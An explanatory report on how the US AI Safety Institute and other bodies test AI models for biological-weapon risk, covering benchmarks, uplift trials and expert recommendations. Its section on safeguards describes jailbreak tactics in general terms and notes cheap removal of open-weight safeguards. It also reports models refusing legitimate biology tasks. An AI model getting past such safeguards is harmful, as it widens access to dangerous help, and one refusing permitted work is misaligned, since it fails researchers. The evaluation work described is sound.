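# From the US AI Safety Institute to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation: what happened to government testing of AI models for biological risk

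## What was the US AI Safety Institute, and how is an AI model tested for biological capability?

The US AI Safety Institute was an office of the US Department of Commerce that tested advanced AI models for dangerous capabilities, including the ability to help someone make a biological weapon. The department announced it in November 2023, under President Joe Biden, and housed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The institute focused on frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. Much of its work was pre-deployment testing, which means examining a model before the developer releases it. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and it changed the name again in autumn 2026.

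The biological tests arose from the fear that a person with bad intentions and little training might use an AI model, which has learned from much of the published scientific literature, to get past obstacles that would otherwise stop them. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all tightened their precautions because they could no longer rule this out, according to *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* (2026) in the Hindustan Times. Testers use the term "uplift" for how much better people do a task with an AI model than with other resources, such as the internet alone. A biological capability evaluation is any test of how well a model can do, or help a person do, biological work that someone could misuse.

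### The institute's powers

NIST maintains the country's measurement standards, sells reference materials that laboratories use to check their instruments, and writes technical guidance that companies mostly adopt by choice. It does not regulate AI and cannot license a model or fine its developer. As part of NIST, the institute had access to measurement experts, but it could not require developers to hand over a model, delay a release or fix a problem.

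The Commerce Department announced the institute on November 1, 2023, two days after Biden signed Executive Order 14110. In the order, he directed NIST to write guidelines for testing AI models, including red-teaming, in which testers play the attacker and try to draw harmful behavior out of a model. He also used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on industrial mobilization, to make companies that trained the largest models report to the government, including the results of any tests they had run on whether a model made biological weapons easier to obtain. This requirement covered only reporting, so companies did not have to hand over their models. Congress passed no law to create the institute, so a later administration could rename or reshape it without a vote.

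President Donald Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. The revocation removed the basis for the reporting duty, but the institute stayed open because the Commerce Department, not the order, had set it up.

The institute received its most detailed instructions on October 24, 2024, in Biden's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The memorandum made the institute the government's main point of contact with private AI developers for voluntary testing before and after release. This testing covered risks from cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons and the ability of AI systems to act on their own, while the Department of Energy was responsible for nuclear risk. Within 180 days, the institute was to seek early access to at least two frontier models and assess, among other things, whether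 they could "accelerate development of biological and/or chemical weapons". Before the models were released, it was to send the results and any advice on reducing the risks to the national security adviser and the developers. It also had to publish guidance on measuring such capabilities and report to the president every year, including on whether its testing methods were good enough.

Biden also directed the Departments of Energy and Homeland Security, together with the institute, to draw up a plan within 210 days for classified evaluations of chemical and biological threats. The plan had to include precautions to keep anyone from mistaking a test for weapons development. The same concern limits all biological testing, because the most realistic test of whether a model can help make a pathogen would be to make one with its help.

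The instruction to test two models was "subject to private sector cooperation", and its deadline was April 22, 2025, three months into Trump's term. It is unclear whether the memorandum is still in force. Biden issued it to meet a requirement of Executive Order 14110, but Trump's revocation of that order did not automatically cancel it. The revoking order also gave Trump's national security adviser 45 days to review all of Biden's national security memoranda and recommend which to rescind. The memorandum is therefore safer to read as a record of what the government wanted tested in late 2024 than as a current instruction.

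### Question sets

Testers use four kinds of biological test. The most common is an examination, in which experts write questions and testers compare the model's score with those of human specialists. In one part of *LABBench2* (2026), a collection of biology research tasks for AI systems, specialists insert one error that would make a laboratory procedure fail and ask the model to find it. Some of the procedures were the specialists' own and unpublished, so a model is less likely to have seen them in training. The prompt asks for a single important error because models otherwise tend to suggest several changes.

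For years such tests were useful because a model that did worse than biologists on practical questions probably could not replace a biologist's advice. Recent models, however, have outscored experts on the Virology Capabilities Test, 322 troubleshooting questions from SecureBio, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts. According to the Hindustan Times, three dozen leading experts who took portions of the test averaged 22%, while recent models working alone scored between 55% and 61%. A researcher at METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, concluded that because models now beat experts on most biology question sets, those sets cannot by themselves rule out risk.

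A high score does not establish risk either. Epoch AI, a research organization, reviewed the biological evaluations of eight AI developers and found that published question sets saturate quickly, meaning that models soon score too high for the test to tell them apart. Even sets designed around practical laboratory skill leave out much of what makes real work hard, so Epoch found it difficult to tell what saturation implies for the risk of a weapon. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a study for the think tank RAND, applied item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each test-taker together. Many tasks no longer distinguished between models, but a group of hard ones still did, and recent gains were mostly in that group. These were also the tasks that theory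 ties to real-world risk, which suggests that an average score can stay flat while models improve on the tasks that matter most.

*AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) is mainly about how far the scores are from an estimate of real risk. Stephen Turner, a data scientist at the University of Virginia with about 15 years in and around biodefense, drew on hundreds of papers covering question sets, trials with people, DNA-order screening and developers' own risk policies. The review is a preprint that has not yet been peer reviewed, but its starting point is hard to dispute. A question set measures answers to questions, while the risk depends on who is asking, whether that person can act on the answer, and what else stands in the way.

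Testers still use question sets because they are quick. A tester can run the same set on every new model and compare the results over time, which is harder with any of the slower methods.

### Models working with tools

A second kind of test gives the model a task instead of a question. The tester connects the model to software so that it can search databases, run code or operate specialized programs, then scores the finished product. A model set up this way is called an AI agent. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026), another RAND study, examined the use of agents that most concerns biosecurity specialists, in which a chatbot chooses and runs biological design software for the user. It concluded that agents' design abilities need their own targeted tests.

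Unlike an examination, these tests can show whether a model completes a long task, notices its own mistakes and picks the right program without an expert's help. Their results depend heavily on the software around the model. Better tools may improve the same model's results, so a poor result can mean a weak model or a poor setup. The tests also produce only a design on a computer, which may look right on the screen but fail in the laboratory. If the design is dangerous, a responsible tester cannot build it to find out whether it works.

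### Trials with human novices

Unlike the first two methods, a novice-uplift trial tests the kind of person the policy is about. Researchers recruit people with little training, randomly assign them to work with or without AI, and compare their results. Random assignment spreads talent, diligence and prior knowledge evenly across the groups, apart from chance, so a difference in results can be attributed to the AI.

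In the cheaper version of the trial, the novices work only at a computer. Scale AI's research arm published such a trial in February 2026, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. Novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without them (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Four of the question sets also had scores from experts using only the internet, and the novices with AI beat the experts on three of them. The models alone often scored higher than the novices using them, which suggests that the novices did not make full use of the models.

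The more expensive version puts people in a laboratory. The largest public example is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), a study run by the non-profit Active Site. The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, none with more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone through five tasks that together modeled the steps of building a virus from its known genetic sequence. All of them could use the internet, and 77 could also use the leading models of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The researchers blocked AI for the other 76. Nobody received written procedures. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them, and the team had registered its main measure of success in advance, so it could not choose a more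 favorable one afterwards.

That measure was completion of the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI completed them (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 with the internet alone (6.6%). The ratio of the first rate to the second is 0.79, with a 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62. A ratio of 1 would mean that AI made no difference. The result is therefore consistent with AI cutting the chance of success to about a quarter, more than doubling it, or anything in between. If two more people in the AI group had finished, that group would have had the higher completion rate.

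After seeing how few people finished, Hong and colleagues fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together, so that results on the easier tasks could inform the estimates for the harder ones. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Because this interval is Bayesian, it has a more direct meaning than the first. Given the model and its assumptions, there is a 95% probability that the true ratio lies inside it. The interval still includes 1, which would mean AI made no difference. The researchers put the probability that the ratio exceeds 1 at 85.5%, which leaves about one chance in seven that AI gave no help or made success less likely. This is a reasonable basis for suspecting that AI helped somewhat, but it isn't enough to establish it, particularly because the team devised this analysis after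 the low completion rates had weakened the planned one.

The trial also does not prove that AI doesn't help. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, and a panel of specialists and practiced forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. The actual rates were so low that the trial lost most of its ability to detect an effect. The team calculated that a trial of this size would have detected a doubling of the odds of finishing only about 36% of the time. The AI group tended to do better on other measures. In growing cells, one of the three core tasks, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded against 55.3% of the others, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The gap was significant among people who attended nearly every session, but this comparison leaves out those who stopped attending and is one of several the team made. The AI group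 was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* described the overall pattern as a positive trend that fell short of statistical significance.

The trial provides little evidence about the models of late 2026, for reasons its own team gives. Its models dated from mid-2025, and GPT-5 reached participants with only about two weeks left, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 only in the final week. A METR researcher who helped run the trial counted four frontier launches while it was under way. Hong and colleagues noted that specialized biology systems had since cut errors in the kind of analysis where the trial's models failed, and that the public would become better at using AI. They warned against reading their figures as a worst-case estimate. The tasks were also easier than real-world work in some respects,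 since the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and did not ask anyone to join the steps into one continuous project.

*Why Didn't LLMs Uplift Novices in the Lab?*, a later analysis by Christopher Rodriguez and three colleagues from SecureBio and RAND, bears on how long the finding will hold. It examined the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models often gave incorrect advice, according to a summary in Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*. Hong and colleagues had also seen signs of this in the trial, where people with AI asked for their first materials sooner than the others but asked for the right ones about as often. Joe Torres, a senior author of the trial, told the Hindustan Times that models would "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". Most people had assumed that novices fail in a laboratory because they lack tacit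 knowledge, which comes from practice and can't be conveyed in text. The trial gave this explanation some support, since both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

The distinction matters for policy. If the barrier was poor manual skill, a better chatbot would change little and the disappointing 2025 result might hold for years, whereas developers fix bad advice with each new model. The transcripts do not show which barrier mattered more, and the answer may differ from task to task, but they weaken the case for taking lasting comfort from the trial.

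Trials of this kind are also slow. METR's researcher reports that this one cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, while companies usually release a model within a few days or weeks of finishing it. He proposed running such trials about twice a year alongside the quick tests, and suggested that government AI safety institutes could run them. He considers the delay acceptable only if the developer can still tighten its safeguards after release. His trial included only novices, and trials with teams of experts would be harder to design because success is harder to define for new research than for a known procedure, and suitable participants are harder to find.

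### Attacks on safeguards

The fourth kind of test is an attack on a developer's safeguards, the measures meant to stop a released model from giving harmful help. These are training that teaches the model to refuse and filters that screen its inputs and outputs. Skilled testers try to get past them, which is often called jailbreaking, by using disguised requests, invented scenarios or long persuasive conversations. A successful attack proves that the safeguard could be beaten, but if the attack fails, it shows only that these testers did not find a way past the safeguard in the time they had.

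A simpler test than the attack test is to ask a model dangerous questions directly and count its refusals. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* tested 52 models on 542 expert-written prompts. Some covered knowledge that a model should withhold from everyone, some covered sensitive research that it should share only with verified scientists, and some were harmless questions that it should answer. The most cautious model refused almost every prompt in the first two groups, and the least cautious refused fewer than one in ten. Over three months, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro became markedly stricter and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro became laxer, so a test shows only how a model's safeguards worked on the day it was run. BioTIER does not yet cover jailbreaks, though SecureBio plans to add them, so a model that refuses its prompts may still answer a dangerous question worded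 to get around its safeguards.

Agents make the judgment harder, because a hazard can be hidden in work that looks ordinary. In *Evaluating calibrated refusal and safe usefulness in dual-use biology settings*, Wintermute, Watson and colleagues (2026) gave agents 61 legitimate analyses adapted from published research and 46 fictional tasks that concealed a danger. The 16 combinations of model and surrounding software they tested refused between 7% and 74% of the legitimate tasks and between 1% and 62% of the dangerous ones.

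This is why testers who want to know what a model can do ask for a version with its safeguards removed. A model that refuses a question scores the same as one that cannot answer it, so testing the public version may underestimate the model's capability. Turner ran into this problem when he used AI agents to check the manuscript of his review for errors. Nearly every model he tried refused part of the work because of its subject. For similar reasons, Hong and colleagues ran their trial without the filters that developers put around their public models.

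Safeguards also may not last. Steph Guerra, who leads RAND's work on AI and biotechnology, explained in RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026) that her team had tested several open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. The team found that the models' abilities were comparable to those of frontier models, and that removing their safeguards was cheap and close to trivial. A determined misuser of an open-weight model will therefore have the version without safeguards. A closed model, which runs only on its developer's computers, is better protected, but Guerra assumes that people will find ways around any single defense. A developer that knows a model's underlying capability can judge how strong the defenses need to be.

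A full assessment tests the model both with and without its safeguards, because testing only the version without them would overstate what an ordinary user gets. The safeguards may make less difference than developers would like. In the Scale AI trial, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the safeguards. Guerra cautions, however, that getting information out of a model is one small step in a long process that also includes obtaining materials, making the agent and releasing it. No test covers all of these steps.

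Only the developer of a closed model can supply the version without safeguards. The institute could ask for that version but had no authority to require it.

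## What did expert reports ask the government to test?

Between August 2024 and April 2025, three expert bodies published reports on AI, biotechnology and American security. One report recommended regular tests of the models behind chatbots, and another recommended continuous evaluation of models trained on biological data. The third dealt mainly with competition against China in biotechnology, and its main safety recommendation does not mention AI models. None of these recommendations called for testing models before release. Biden set that goal in a memorandum in October 2024.

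### Chatbots or biological AI models

Bill Drexel and Caleb Withers of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, worried most about foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. Their 2024 report, *AI and the Evolution of Biological National Security Risks*, recommended "regular, rigorous assessments" of what these models can do in biology, covering the full life cycle of a biological weapon. Current tests mostly concern laboratory work, and such tests alone can't settle the disagreement among experts that the report describes. The less worried experts point to the practical difficulty of making, storing and spreading a weapon, where a plot can fail in many ways, while the more worried ones point to experiments in which researchers built powerful viruses from commercial supplies with apparent ease.

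Drexel and Withers focused on foundation models because they expected these models to help people outside governments acquire biological agents faster. They were particularly concerned about troubleshooting. Making a working agent takes repeated attempts, and a model that can explain why an experiment failed shortens each round of trial and error. The Virology Capabilities Test, on which recent models have outscored experts, measures roughly this ability.

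Drexel and Withers also wanted policymakers to monitor, alongside the models, developments that no test of a chatbot would catch. Cloud laboratories, which run experiments for paying customers, might let an attacker buy the practical skill he lacks. Research into why some genetic groups are more susceptible to a disease and more precise engineering of viruses could both help someone design a weapon against those groups.

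Biden's 2023 executive order called for a study of AI and biosecurity, which the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, private institutions that advise the government, carried out. In June 2024, officials from the Defense Department and the White House told the study committee that they wanted a balanced account of benefits and risks. The resulting report, *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), covered biological AI models, which learn from data such as DNA or protein sequences and can predict or design biological molecules. General-purpose chatbots were outside its scope, but the committee did consider a future in which a chatbot operates these models for its user. Lee and colleagues at RAND later tested that arrangement.

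The committee considered three harmful uses of biological AI models and asked how much the models add to what a person could already do. It found that available models could already design toxins, some of which might get past the checks that DNA manufacturers run on orders. The committee expected any harm from these toxins to stay local because toxins do not spread from person to person. It thought models might capture a few specific features linked to a pathogen's virulence, but that scarce data and the complexity of infection limited their use in making an existing pathogen more harmful. The committee found that no available model could design a virus from scratch, and it knew of no dataset that could train one to do so. Someone would also still have to produce whatever a model designs, which the committee considered a serious obstacle unless automated laboratories improve.

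These findings are about the science, not about whether anyone intends to cause harm. The National Academies committee used no classified information and did not present its report as a threat assessment. An intelligence agency that knew a group was trying to obtain a toxin might not be reassured by the conclusion that the harm would be local.

The two studies examined different models, so their conclusions do not conflict, but a government that followed only one could fail to test either models that design proteins or chatbots that could coach a novice through laboratory work. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, addressed the first gap after the institute became the center. Its report *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* recommended that the center lead evaluations of the most advanced biological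 design tools, the report's term for biological AI models that produce designs. The recommendation included non-commercial tools, because academic groups build many of these models and an office that dealt only with the large AI companies would never see them.

### When a result should lead to action

Besides tests, the National Academies committee recommended that the Defense Department and the US AI Safety Institute develop an "if-then" strategy, which would set out in advance what officials should look for and what should trigger a response.

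The strategy starts with data because a biological AI model can learn only from existing measurements, which are often slow and expensive to make. AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, learned from about 200,000 protein structures in a public database. The committee therefore treated a new, high-quality dataset as an early sign of a possible new capability. Under the strategy, if researchers establish clear links between the sequences of viruses and the severity of the disease they cause, for example, the government should test whether AI models can predict or design virulence. If a model can infer from genetic data how pathogens spread and cause disease, officials should watch for attempts to modify existing pathogens. If a model can predictably generate a new virus that can replicate, they should assess the risk that someone would use it to develop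 a weapon.

The National Academies committee wrote that officials would need benchmarks to track data and capabilities, and thresholds that would trigger risk assessment and mitigation when a model crossed them. The assessment would also cover who might use the technology, how suitable it was for a weapon, and how well the country could limit the damage. Under this approach, officials would not need to predict how fast AI will improve and would have no reason to restrict a tool because of something it might do one day.

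The approach also has practical weaknesses. The committee acknowledged that nobody can calculate how much data a model needs to acquire a particular ability, so the first warning would rest on judgment. The approach works best for public datasets, because a company could assemble a private one without telling anybody. The committee recommended that officials respond to danger, but it did not specify what mitigation would follow or who could order it, and it proposed no new powers over developers.

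Even with a good strategy, someone has to decide when a model has crossed a threshold. In a RAND (2026) interview, the host described an experiment in which scientists used AI models to design entirely new viruses. These viruses infect bacteria, not people, so they are not weapons. But the committee's example covered any new virus that can replicate, provided that the model could generate one predictably. One team's success may not make the result predictable, so officials could reasonably disagree about whether it should trigger an assessment. The recommendation leaves that decision to the Defense Department and the institute.

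Chatbots present a similar problem. They were outside the main study, but the committee behind the National Academies report discussed how testers assess them and asked what grade would justify calling a model good at mathematics. There is no agreed answer for mathematics or biology, so a threshold based on a score would be uncertain too. The committee called the science of evaluation nascent and wanted more research on methods.

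The committee did not recommend automatic restrictions in response to a warning. It concluded that screening users is prone to false alarms and needs more research. The developers of AlphaFold 3, for example, had tried to stop people from using their online service to design certain viral sequences. As a result, the service turned away vaccine researchers working on mpox, who got access only after several weeks. In an outbreak, a delay that long could itself cause harm.

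Drexel and Withers were more open to mandatory controls, but only for biological design tools. They suggested that the government might eventually license a narrow set of these tools if potentially catastrophic abilities began to appear. For foundation models, they recommended investment in better safeguards, including "unlearning", which removes hazardous knowledge from a model after training. In their executive summary, they do not propose licensing chatbots or say what should happen if a test shows that one has dangerous abilities.

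### Who should test, and whether developers must cooperate

The National Academies committee recommended that the Defense Department and the institute do the work together. Biden's memorandum had given the Defense Department a smaller role, advising on the plan for classified evaluations. Drexel and Withers named no agency in their summary. In March 2025, when the Trump administration invited suggestions for its AI Action Plan, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) recommended directing the institute "or its equivalent" to develop methods for testing AI models for biosecurity vulnerabilities. The wording allowed for another body to take over the institute's job, and three months later the administration renamed the institute.

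The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB), which Congress created, published its final report on April 8, 2025. The commission examined the convergence of AI and biotechnology, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology*. But its main concern was that the United States might lose its lead to China. The first recommendation in NSCEB's *Charting the Future of Biotechnology* (2025) is to create a National Biotechnology Coordination Office. The recommendation closest to the institute's work, in NSCEB's *Protect Against the Harms of Biotechnology*, is that Congress direct the executive branch to advance safe, secure and responsible biotechnology.

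That recommendation does not call for pre-deployment testing or mention AI models or the institute. Slides on the commission's proposals, hosted by the National Academies, give its reasons: existing oversight is blunt and reactive, leadership is scattered across the government, and policy cannot keep pace with innovation. The commission also thought the current system put too heavy a burden on researchers. An administration could act on all of this by reforming the rules for laboratories, without testing any AI models.

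CSIS's analysts wanted the center to lead evaluations of biological design tools. It would draw on the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), a group of experts from several agencies that the center convenes, and on the international network of AI safety institutes. They also urged lawmakers to fund NIST and the center in proportion to their responsibilities. Their recommendation on testing places no duty on developers.

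Researchers at Harvard's Belfer Center proposed a more forceful arrangement, in which the government would license private technical auditors to enforce biosecurity safeguards in frontier models. The government would define the safety outcomes, and standards from NIST or the center would support the audits. This would give testing the legal force that the institute lacked, but it would move much of the work out of government. It would also shift the emphasis from what a model can do to whether its safeguards work.

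The timing of testing matters as much as authority. "Regular" and "continuous" testing can take place entirely after release, which does little good for an open-weight model because nobody can recall the copies people have downloaded. The National Academies' approach tracks the abilities of a whole class of models, so it is less tied to release dates than Biden's memorandum, which called for testing around the release of particular models.

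### How soon the danger might arrive

In August 2024, Drexel and Withers judged that AI had so far had a marginal effect on biological risk, and the CNAS (2024) press release described an AI-powered catastrophe as largely speculative. Drexel and Withers expected foundation models to become useful to attackers soon, but thought it was hopeless to predict exactly when. They also cited a July 2023 warning to Congress by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that there was a substantial risk that within two to three years AI would greatly widen the range of people able to carry out a large-scale biological attack.

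That period ended in July 2026 without a known attack of this kind, but Amodei's warning was about capability. His forecast is hard to judge because developers took their own precautions and the 2025 laboratory trial was inconclusive. The case for testing doesn't depend on his date, since Drexel and Withers recommended regular assessments even though they considered the effect marginal at the time.

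By August 2026 the tone had changed. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) described abilities once confined to state programs as increasingly available to new actors because of AI, cheaper DNA synthesis and laboratory automation. Elizabeth Sherwood-Randall, who led the Belfer Center project, had been Biden's homeland security adviser. The report treated general-purpose models and biological AI tools as separate problems, with findings and recommendations for each. It also discussed legislation, legal liability and the Defense Production Act, the basis of Biden's reporting rule. It covered AI models in its chapter on prevention, and later chapters dealt with detecting an outbreak, tracing its source, responding and recovering.

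RAND's strategy, published the same month, also spreads the effort across many defenses. Its lead author, Steph Guerra, had previously worked at NIST, where she built up the government's capacity to evaluate AI models for national security risks. The strategy plans for events at least ten times the scale of COVID-19 and proposes nine measures that together would obstruct an attacker at different points. With defenses layered this way, a model that fails a test is one weakness among several, and the other protections are still needed even if every model passes.

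RAND divides the risks into three, which helps in judging how much a testing program covers. The first risk is that a model makes it easier for a person to acquire a weapon, which uplift trials measure. The second is that it helps someone evade the controls on dangerous materials, such as the screening of DNA orders. The third is that it designs a biological weapon not found in nature, and biological AI models matter most for this risk. A government that only gave chatbots virology exams would learn something about the first risk but very little about the other two.

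### Criteria for judging the government's record

These recommendations support five criteria. The first is that the government should test models regularly for abilities specific to biology, as both CNAS and the National Academies recommended. CNAS recommended broader tests, covering the whole life cycle of a weapon. A general intelligence test or a single round of biological tests would not be enough.

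The testing should also cover biological AI models. The National Academies made them the main subject of their strategy, and CSIS explicitly asked the center to evaluate them. Even thorough tests of only the large companies' chatbots would not meet this criterion.

The National Academies wanted risk assessment and mitigation to follow when a test result crossed a danger threshold. This is a modest demand because it does not require the power to block a release. It would be met if a developer strengthened its safeguards because of a government test, but not if everyone ignored a warning.

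Johns Hopkins recommends that the government develop methods for biological testing, and the Belfer Center proposal calls for standards that auditors could apply. A government body could develop methods and standards while testing few models itself, so this should not substitute for testing. CSIS says funding for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation should match its responsibilities.

These recommendations leave out three other plausible criteria. None specifically calls for staff with both biological expertise and security clearances, although classified testing would be impossible without such people. None calls for the government to publish its results or to have access to models before release. Biden's memorandum came closer on all three points, since it provided for classified evaluations, published guidance on measuring dangerous capabilities, and early access to at least two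 frontier models. Access before release is therefore best treated as the government's own commitment, which officials could abandon while still following every recommendation the experts made.

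## What biological testing did the institute do before the 2025 cuts?

The government first secured access to unreleased models through two agreements that NIST announced on August 29, 2024, eight weeks before Biden made such access official policy. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, Anthropic and OpenAI each signed a memorandum of understanding giving the institute access to their major new models before and after release. The institute and the companies would also study how to measure and reduce risks. The institute planned to work with its British counterpart, the AI Safety Institute (UK AISI, renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025), to suggest safety improvements to both companies.

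OpenAI and Anthropic signed their agreements voluntarily. The agreements were memorandums of understanding, which usually record what the parties intend without binding them. Sixteen companies, including these two, had already made voluntary safety commitments to the Biden administration. According to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute*, the new agreements went further because they let the government examine the models.

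NIST withheld the texts of the agreements, and a spokesperson cited "commercial sensitivities" in Nextgov/FCW's *OpenAI, Anthropic to collab with NIST on AI safety testing*. Outsiders therefore can't tell how many days of access the companies promised, whether they had to supply a version without safeguards, whether they had to respond to a worrying result, or what counted as a "major" model. If each company could decide which of its models were major, it could skip a test without breaking the agreement.

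The British institute started testing before the American one. Anthropic gave UK AISI the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet to test before its release in June 2024, and UK AISI shared its results with the American institute under a partnership the two had signed in April, the trade publication MeriTalk reported.

### The TRAINS Taskforce

Most of the knowledge needed to test whether a model could help make a weapon is outside NIST. On November 20, 2024, the institute announced the TRAINS Taskforce to bring in experts from other agencies. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists chemical and biological security, nuclear security, cybersecurity and conventional military capabilities among the taskforce's subjects. The members were to develop new tests, assess national security risks together and run joint red-teaming exercises.

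The institute chaired the taskforce. The other founding members were the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main medical research agency. Of these, NIH most clearly had biological expertise. The Energy Department brought ten of its national laboratories, some of which do biological research. From the Defense Department, NIST named the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office and the National Security Agency, which specialize in AI and signals intelligence respectively. NIST did not name the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the national public health agency, among the first members.

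The laboratories did not always send biologists. According to PNNL (2024), the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory sent Jessica Baweja, an applied psychologist who led its work on AI literacy, and Nathan Hodas, who led its investment in generative AI. Biological specialists from NIH and Homeland Security did help with at least one test, the biological part of the institute's work on OpenAI's o1 model, according to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*.

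The taskforce continued after the institute was renamed. NIST said in a note dated May 2026 that the taskforce had more than ten member agencies. It did not name the new members, and the growth in membership is no evidence of how many biological tests the agencies ran.

### The biology questions in the two joint tests

The institute published results for two models that it tested before their release in 2024. The first was an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released on October 22, and the second was OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, released on December 5. UK AISI tested both models in parallel, and the two bodies shared their findings with each developer before release. Both developers have since replaced these models several times, so the results are now useful mainly as a record of how the government tested.

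The published biological results all come from the US institute. UK AISI withheld its biological findings on both models, so outsiders can't tell whether they were more worrying than the US results.

The report on Claude (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) describes a test based on LAB-Bench, a public collection of 1,967 multiple-choice questions about practical research and the forerunner of LABBench2. The American testers preferred it to tests of textbook knowledge because models already matched experts on many of those, so they would learn little about risk from a slightly higher score. They used five of LAB-Bench's eight question sets, a total of 1,166 questions.

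Three of these sets are most directly relevant to misuse. One tests whether a model can interpret and alter DNA and protein sequences, another covers cloning (here, joining pieces of DNA in several steps), and the third tests whether it can troubleshoot laboratory procedures. The other two test whether it can read the figures and tables in research papers.

LAB-Bench already included answers from experts with PhD-level training, so the institute had a human baseline without recruiting anyone. Because those experts could use software on the sequence and cloning questions, the institute let the models write and run Python code with standard biology packages on the same two sets. Before the full test, staff checked the logs of trial runs for common errors and adjusted the setup.

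The institute also adjusted the human scores, because the experts could skip questions but the models had to answer every one. For each skipped question, it gave the experts the success rate of a random guess. This probably understates their ability a little, since someone who knows the field can often rule out a wrong answer.

US AISI and UK AISI (2024) tested o1 on the same five sets, with the same human baseline. The results against the experts are below. The models used tools on the first two sets.

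| Question set | Questions | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet against experts | o1 against experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA and protein sequences | 600 | Slightly better | Weaker, but close |
| Cloning | 33 | Weaker | Weaker on single attempts, about equal on the most common of 20 answers |
| Laboratory procedures | 108 | Weaker | Weaker |
| Figures in papers | 181 | Weaker | Weaker |
| Tables in papers | 244 | About equal | About equal |

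The institute also compared each new model with others already available. It compared the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the earlier version and with OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview, and o1 with the same models plus the upgraded Claude. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* describes that model's performance in biology as comparable to the others', and NIST reported much the same for o1. In the Claude test, staff had tuned their software mainly for the two Claude models, which biased the comparison toward finding the new one more capable. They considered this the cautious choice, but it makes small differences between the models hard to interpret.

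### How far to trust the scores

The testers published their biology scores only as bars on charts, so readers have to estimate the numbers or rely on phrases such as "significantly weaker" and "slightly better". For cybersecurity, they gave exact figures. The upgraded Claude solved 32.5% of 40 public challenges, while the best comparison model solved 35%.

Each bar came with a margin of one standard error, which the Claude testers calculated by dividing the spread of scores across the questions by the square root of the number of questions. For answers that are simply right or wrong, this margin is at most about 2 percentage points on the 600 sequence questions and almost 9 points on the 33 cloning questions. A 95% interval is roughly twice as wide in each direction, so a model could appear equal to the experts on cloning when it was well ahead of them or well behind. The margins reflect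 only the choice of questions, and the o1 testers warned that a different software setup could shift the results further.

Without tools, the upgraded Claude scored significantly below the experts on every question set except the tables. With Python and the biology packages, it scored above them on the sequence questions, but the tools had no clear effect on cloning. The sequence result may be the most useful finding of the two tests, because the packages are free and testing the model alone would have missed an ability that ordinary users could get.

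On the cloning questions, o1 fell short of the experts when it answered each question once, but matched them when the testers asked each question 20 times and took the most frequent answer. A user could do the same without understanding any biology. In cybersecurity, the testers could credit a model with a success if any one of ten attempts worked, because a hacker can easily check whether a break-in succeeded. A novice with 20 different cloning plans could check them only by trying them in a laboratory.

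The testers did not repeat this exercise on the sequence questions because it would have taken 12,000 runs per model. If they had, o1 might well have caught up with the experts on those questions too.

The institute also rewrote 200 of the sequence questions so that models had to supply the answer themselves, to check whether they had been scoring well by eliminating wrong options. Scores generally fell, for o1 and the other models, which suggests that the multiple-choice format had inflated them. Part of the drop came from strict marking, however. Many of o1's wrong answers were off by one, such as a length of 380 where the answer key had 379.

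### Limits of the tests

Neither NIST nor the testers disclosed how long the testers had the models, saying only that access was limited. NIST announced its agreement with Anthropic 54 days before the upgraded Claude came out, so the institute probably had the model for less than eight weeks. In that time, staff tried the tests on a small group of tasks, fixed the faults they found, ran the full set and wrote up the results.

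The early version of o1 was harder to test because it often failed to call tools or format its answers properly. The testers added ways for it to recover from errors, found more faults after the first full run, and ran everything again. They warned that a version of o1 better suited to using tools might score higher. They also spent far less on each task than a human would have cost, so the results may also understate what the models could do for that reason.

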